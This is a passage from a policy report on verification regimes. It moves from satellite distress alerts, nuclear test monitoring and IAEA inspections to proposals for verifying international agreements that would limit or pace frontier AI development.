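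### An alert is not a rescue

Under Cospas-Sarsat's management policy (Cospas-Sarsat, 2025), participants are responsible only for processing the data and forwarding it to the authority that each country has named. The policy states that the satellites, ground stations and control centres are not part of the rescue services.

Some of those authorities are hard to reach. Control centres regularly send test messages to the national contact points they serve, and a test succeeds only if somebody at the other end replies. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count. In 2024 they tested 165 contact points:

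- 11 never replied.
- 8 replied to fewer than a fifth of the tests.
- 17 replied to between a fifth and a half.

In total, 36 contact points, or 21.8%, have a poor record, and the share has stayed close to 20% since 2020. Most of them are in Africa near the equator, and direct engagement by ICAO and the International Maritime Organization has not solved the problem. Written agreements seem to help, since the contact points that have signed them have generally become more responsive. Control centres have signed 56 with the contact points they serve since 2013, although the ones willing to sign may have been more committed to begin with.

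A missed test does not prove that a real alert would go unanswered, since staff may ignore what they know to be a test. But the system can correctly locate an approved beacon within minutes of its activation without anyone setting out to help. The satellites' performance does not measure the rescue response, which depends on a government that the programme does not control.

### Listening for nuclear explosions

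The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network to detect them, because a government that tests a weapon in secret will not report it. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and more than 300 of these facilities are in place.

| Stations | Number planned | What they detect |
|---|---|---|
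| Seismic | 170 | Shock waves through the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound waves in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |

The seismic stations locate an explosion by comparing when its waves arrive at each station, much as Cospas-Sarsat compares arrival times at several satellites to locate a beacon. The waves carry no identity code, so the network then has to identify the type of event. An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault. An explosion normally produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake that sends waves of similar strength through the Earth's interior.

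North Korea has never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the treaty's monitoring network detected all six of the country's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. After the 2009 test, the stations recorded the shock but found no radioactive gas. Fifty-five days after the February 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive xenon. North Korea had announced both tests, so there was little doubt about what they were. A state that denied a test could have argued that a shock without radioactive gas proved nothing.

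Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, host countries own and operate the monitoring stations under common rules, and the treaty organisation pays most of the cost. Every signatory can receive both the raw data and the Vienna centre's analysis, so a country that distrusts the centre or the United States can do its own calculations. Member states, not the centre, judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

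The treaty allows inspectors to visit a site to settle a doubtful case. A state would have to request the inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council would have to approve it. The inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, disturbed ground and aftershocks.

None of this can happen until the treaty enters into force, and all 44 states named in an annex must ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The organisation has held large practice inspections, including one in Jordan in 2014, but no state has to admit a real one.

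Signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began building its sensor network straight away, but three decades later they still have no right under it to inspect a suspected country's territory. One reason is that the network has uncontroversial uses. Its data help tsunami warning centres, and in November 2017 two of its hydroacoustic stations recorded a sound from near the last known position of the missing Argentine submarine *San Juan*. Inspections expose a particular country to accusation, and they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect, a decision in which the states with the most to hide have a say.

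### What nuclear inspectors learned from Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had inspectors in the field for decades, but they used to have rights mainly to check what states declared. Iraq exploited this by hiding some of its enrichment work in other buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad where inspectors regularly checked the declared material. After the 1991 war, information from a defector helped inspectors find the equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when the inspectors tried to photograph trucks taking it away.

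The agency already had a legal right to ask for special inspections of undeclared places. In practice it needed a reason to ask, and its ordinary visits did not provide one. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to give inspectors more information and more access. A state that accepts it must do more than account for its nuclear material:

- It reports its uranium mines, its nuclear research, its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and its exports of such equipment.
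- It normally admits inspectors to places they ask to see on 24 hours' notice, or on two hours' notice for other buildings at a site they are already visiting.
- It allows them to wipe surfaces and test the dust, which can contain traces of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency compares countries' declarations and its inspection results with satellite images, trade records and information from governments. It concludes that a country as a whole shows no sign of undeclared nuclear material only if the country has accepted the Additional Protocol as well as ordinary safeguards and the agency has finished a broad evaluation. More than 130 states have the protocol in force, but joining is voluntary. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021, so inspectors lost access to places where they would have looked for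 undeclared work.

The North Korean case in the early 1990s showed that good detection does not guarantee an effective response. Samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had separated. In February 1993 the IAEA's board saw American satellite photographs of two suspected waste sites, and the agency asked to visit them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

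The 1993 case also combined two kinds of evidence that are often treated as alternatives. The agency's own samples prompted the question, and photographs from a national intelligence service showed inspectors where to look.

### What AI verification would ask of states

AI proposals mostly follow the later nuclear model, in which the state under inspection admits outsiders and several methods serve as checks on one another. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have adopted measures that include reporting by developers, but that such reports do not replace outside verification.

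Baker and colleagues' RAND paper sets out six layers of verification, designed so that a violator who defeated one would still have to get past the others. Each layer would require the inspected state to agree to some measure.

| Layer | What the state would have to accept |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that produce evidence for a foreign or international verifier |
| Taps on the network cables between chips | Outside equipment that handles sensitive data |
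| Sensors for power use and similar traces | Sealed devices inside its data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes | A safe way for its own citizens to report it |
| Interviews with staff | Questions to people who know its secrets |
| Intelligence gathering | Nothing, although it could agree not to obstruct |

A government that treats such reports as treason would find the whistleblower layer difficult to accept. The devices are difficult for any government to accept, because the data on those cables could include military work or the parameters of a model worth billions of dollars. Baker and colleagues want devices that can confirm compliance without revealing the data, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. The researchers also warn that the system could be abused, or could concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it.

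Scher and Thiergart see a trade-off between how soon states could verify an agreement and how intrusive the methods would be. If governments were alarmed enough, they could act with little preparation by stationing inspectors in data centres or shutting down machines they could not check. Methods that protect secrets better need years of development. A government that waits for a crisis will therefore have only the most intrusive methods, which other governments are least likely to accept.

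Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make the pessimistic assumption that a capable state will spend heavily on cheating. They still think states could verify some agreements on large-scale AI if they invest in the technology and install the equipment. Like Baker and colleagues, they combine evidence from chips, separate devices and people.

The three groups disagree more about how much is ready than about what might work. None of them proposes a system that a rival government could join as easily as Cospas-Sarsat, where a government can contribute a satellite receiver without letting anyone into its buildings.

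### Relying on national intelligence instead

States can also watch one another without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state tried to gain a decisive lead with very advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could start with cyberattacks on a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

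The strategy requires a state to know what its rivals are doing, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies, hackers and satellites to find out. This approach doesn't require anyone to admit inspectors or agree on a compute threshold. Large projects need many people, big sites and long supply chains, which intelligence agencies can investigate. Unlike an AI inspectorate, these agencies already exist.

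Arms control has relied on national intelligence before. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1972 treaty on missile defences with "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things to prevent verification. But both sides had consented to this monitoring, and they were counting objects such as launchers and radars, which satellites could see, whereas satellites can't see the work inside a data centre.

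It is also hard to persuade others with secret intelligence, and one government can act on a mistake in it that others have no means of correcting. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the Security Council with intelligence that Iraq was hiding weapons programmes. The following month the IAEA's director reported that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and later searches showed that the inspectors had been right.

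Mistakes matter more when the response is sabotage. With the error rates assumed earlier for a power meter, about half of first alarms would be false. An inspectorate could tolerate that because it would take a second look, but a government that believed it had days to stop a rival might not wait for one. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise the danger and suggest ways to reduce it, including inspections by AI systems that could check a project without exposing its secrets to human inspectors. Such inspections would again require consent.

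Most supporters of layered verification, including Baker and colleagues, accept intelligence as one source of evidence. They disagree with the deterrence view about whether it is enough by itself. Intelligence alone might reveal a project that occupies one of the world's largest data centres, but it is much less likely to be enough for a treaty with a low compute threshold, which small hidden sites could break.

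### Company and government positions in late 2026

Companies and governments talked much more about slowing AI development in the second half of 2026, and they had to explain how anyone would verify a slowdown. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter also called for international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counted over 1,300 signatories.

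The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together. Governments would then have working methods before they needed a treaty, as they did with Cospas-Sarsat.

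In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a three-step plan that starts with verification (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). First, every leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, where he acknowledges "the challenges of verifying compliance".

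In November he moved on to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for a US law:

- Companies assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders test and audit them.
- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- Speed limits prevent AI from improving itself without human control.
- The government can slow the most advanced development.

By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep export controls on chips.

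Embedded evaluators could learn far more about a training run than anyone could from satellites or power meters. They could read the code, talk to the engineers and notice if the company had an undisclosed project. But they can do this only at a company that lets them in or that a government can compel to do so. They don't help with foreign laboratories or secret state programmes, which are the hardest part of an international agreement.

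The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026), although the administration was considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). The audits go further than self-reporting, but the accord covers American companies and gives other countries no way to check the companies' compliance.

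Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Like a distress beacon, a hotline relies on the party in trouble to raise the alarm. It could help in an accident that both governments want to contain, but neither is likely to use it to report its own violation.

A binding agreement would need much more, and supporters disagree about how to get there. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and it centres on verification because the two countries do not trust each other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that better verification would be enough. He argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to bring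 about a mutual one.

Some researchers in China and the United States still think verification can change what governments are willing to sign. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with Chinese and American authors, argues that greater confidence in each other's compliance could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate. The paper, published on 24 November 2026, draws on lessons from earlier cooperation. Researchers from rival countries can agree on methods fairly easily, as the engineers did in Leningrad in 1979, but their governments would still have to decide whom to let into their data centres.
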